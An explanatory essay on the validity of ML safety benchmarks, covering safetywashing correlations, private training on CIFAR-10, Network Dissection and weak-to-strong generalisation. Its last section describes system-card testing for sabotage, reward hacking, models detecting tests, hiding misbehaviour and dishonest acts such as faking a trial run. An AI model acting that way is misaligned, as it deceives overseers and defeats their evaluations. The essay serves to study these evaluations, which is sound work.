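Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher, points out that the same accuracy can mean different things in different tasks. An accuracy of 80% might be good enough for sorting irises, but someone about to eat a mushroom may want at least 99%. An average over several datasets is therefore hard to interpret, even if each score is correct.

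A narrow test can be sound for a narrow claim. A finite sample can support a conclusion about a much larger population if somebody defines the population and draws the sample from it. If a classifier correctly sorts 95% of 10,000 parts chosen at random from a production line, we know its accuracy on that line to within half a percentage point, until the parts or the lighting change. SVHN comes fairly close to meeting these conditions as a test of reading house numbers in Street View images.

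Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as audits, error analysis and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. A narrow test can also predict something about other data. Model rankings often carry over from ImageNet to other collections of web photographs, so ImageNet is useful for choosing a network even though it doesn't measure vision in general. But most safety claims depend on how often the best model will fail, which a ranking doesn't show.

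### Safety scores that follow general ability

Some safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, so a developer can train a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing* and measured which benchmarks allow it.

A language model's capability score is its value on a weighted combination of 12 tests of general ability, each put on the same scale. The weights come from a principal component analysis of 26 chat models' scores, which finds the combination on which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. For image models, the capability score is accuracy on ImageNet.

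They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation. If no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80, or 80%. Identical orders give 100% and opposite orders −100%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

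| Image test | What it scores | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Confidence and accuracy together | 98.5% |
| ImageNet-A | Accuracy on unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| RMS calibration error | How well confidence matches accuracy | 15.2% |
| PGD at 8/255 | Accuracy on attacked images | −41.8% |

Two of these tests are supposed to measure calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In a simplified form that uses only the classifier's confidence in its chosen answer, the Brier score is the sum of two terms:

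Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A lower Brier score is better. A classifier that is 60% accurate and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. One that is 95% accurate and always 100% confident is overconfident, but it scores 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. The overconfident classifier gets the better score because it is more accurate. The RMS calibration error avoids this problem because it is the square root of the first term alone.

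The negative result for PGD may be partly due to the choice of models. Of the 64 models in the paper's list, 52 are versions of four networks, and nearly all of these versions were trained against attacks of different strengths. Adversarial training tends to lower ordinary accuracy, which would produce a negative correlation in this group. The calibration results are also a little uncertain, because the main text mentions 44 models and the appendix lists 27. All four tests use ImageNet pictures, so the figures don't apply directly to CIFAR-10.

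Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with general ability. Among the language tests, the correlation was 82.2% for knowledge of everyday ethics and 81.2% for avoiding common misconceptions. It was between −28% and −43% for three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules). For sycophancy it was −66.8%, which means more capable models tended to be more inclined to repeat the user's opinion.

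A property that correlates highly with capability can still matter for safety. A network that makes fewer mistakes on hard photographs may well cause fewer accidents. But ordinary progress already brings that improvement, so comparing scores across models can't show that a safety method helped. A fairer test is to train the same network with and without the method. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since random numbers would have one too. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark, which is easy to calculate once the scores exist.

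### Private learning on CIFAR-10

In research on private training, it is similarly hard to tell whether an improvement comes from a new method or a better starting network. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. It uses ε and δ in the same way as the unlearning competition. One example can change an outcome's probability by a factor of at most about 3,000 if ε is 8, and about 2.7 if ε is 1.

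The privacy limit greatly reduces accuracy. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites a network trained on ImageNet alone that reached only 39.2% accuracy with ε = 8, and another that reached 86.8% with ε = 1 after pretraining on four billion web images without any privacy limit. According to *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), researchers have pretrained models on Places365, ImageNet or Google's JFT collection, then fine-tuned them privately on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

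Tramèr and colleagues question whether the second stage involves much private learning. Every class in CIFAR-10 is also in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet can already recognize these classes and mainly has to adapt to smaller images. CLIP scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using any of CIFAR-10's training images, so it satisfies differential privacy for those images with ε = 0. The best accuracy is about 99%, so private training can add less than three points.

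Real private data may have much less in common with the web. Tramèr and colleagues quote the developers of BASIC-L, a large model trained on web pictures, who reported 59.6% on the medical dataset PCam, only slightly better than guessing. The model was not fine-tuned for that test. In a later study that they cite, pretrained networks fine-tuned privately on medical data, including chest X-rays, did nearly as well as the best networks trained without privacy. The study did not compare them with networks trained privately from scratch, so it doesn't show how much the pretraining contributed. A hospital choosing a method should look for results on medical images, both with and without pretraining.

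Calling the finished model private can also mislead, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning images. The model may still reveal pictures from its pretraining data. People may have put those pictures online for another purpose, or may not know that they are there.

### Checking a method against known answers

Small public datasets are better suited to testing safety methods than to showing that a system is safe. Researchers have every training image, can retrain the network (as in the unlearning tests), and can introduce a fault on purpose to see whether a method finds it. A method that fails these tests is unlikely to be trustworthy on systems where the right answer is unknown.

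In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used labelled images to find out what individual units of a network respond to. Each unit produces a map of where in a picture it responds. They marked the strongest 0.5% of each unit's responses and compared the marked areas with the labelled areas for 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, wheels and colours. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the intersection over union of the marked and labelled areas was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of 100 pixels pass if they share eight, but changing it hardly affected how the networks ranked.

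A network's accuracy can't show how easy the network is to interpret. Bau and colleagues studied an AlexNet trained on Places, which had learned to detect objects although the dataset's labels named only scenes. To test whether single units matched concepts better than mixtures of units did, they rotated the last image-processing layer, replacing each of its 256 units with a random mixture of them all. The rest of the network can undo the rotation exactly, so the network could classify scenes just as well, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Networks trained on Places had detectors for more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects.

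People agreed with 71% of the method's descriptions for the last of these layers but only 37% for the first, where the labels had few suitable concepts. The method can't name a concept that is missing from its labels, and a match doesn't prove that the network uses the unit in its decisions. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), examined how a network's design and training affect its units, and linked interpretable units to features that work well on other tasks. The method lets researchers compare how interpretable different networks are, but it doesn't show that any of them is safe.

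Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how people could train a model more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of people, because they could count its mistakes. In the image version, AlexNet labelled 40,000 of ImageNet's validation pictures. The researchers then took stronger networks already trained on unlabelled pictures and trained a new last layer for each on AlexNet's labels. They tested these networks on the remaining 10,000 pictures.

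If the strong network merely copied AlexNet, it would be no more accurate than AlexNet. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gap recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak model's accuracy)

AlexNet's own accuracy was 56.6%.

| Strong network | With AlexNet's labels | With true labels | Gap recovered |
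|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Vision Transformer | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both networks did better than their teacher. In the main experiments, on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a much weaker model, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident answers. The methods worked much less well for predicting which answers people prefer. The image networks were pretrained without labels, which is an advantage over the language tests, where the models' pretraining data already included many human answers.

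The type of mistake matters as much as the number. In a separate experiment, strong models largely ignored random errors but copied errors that followed an easily learned pattern. Human mistakes may also follow a pattern that future models can easily learn, since those models will have learned a great deal about human behaviour. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against the true labels many times during development, which would be impossible where people can't judge the answers.

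A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives limits on the strong model's error and concludes that the approach works only if the weak model itself generalises well and is well calibrated. It also warns against training the strong model for too long on weak labels. The ImageNet experiment shows that a student can outperform its teacher in a case where researchers can check the result, but it is not yet known whether people could supervise a superhuman model this way.

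### What developers' system cards test

Developers now publish a system card, a report on testing and safeguards, with each major model. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers honesty, capability for sabotage, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) and whether the model detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes training GPT-6 Astra to follow safety restrictions, and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. No fixed set of labelled images elicits such behaviour, because a classifier that only assigns each image one of ten labels has no instructions or permissions to violate and no one to deceive.

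These tests also have validity problems. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use, and a fall in detected misbehaviour could mean that the model has become better at hiding it, a worry raised in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. The tests also change, so a comparison has to specify the version. OpenAI updated some of Astra's alignment evaluations in September 2026, less than three weeks after the model's release. Some misbehaviour is also very rare. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate below 0.0002% for dishonest acts such as pretending to do a trial run while posting a real comment. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 responses, the same size as the CIFAR-10 test set, would have at most a 2% chance of containing one.
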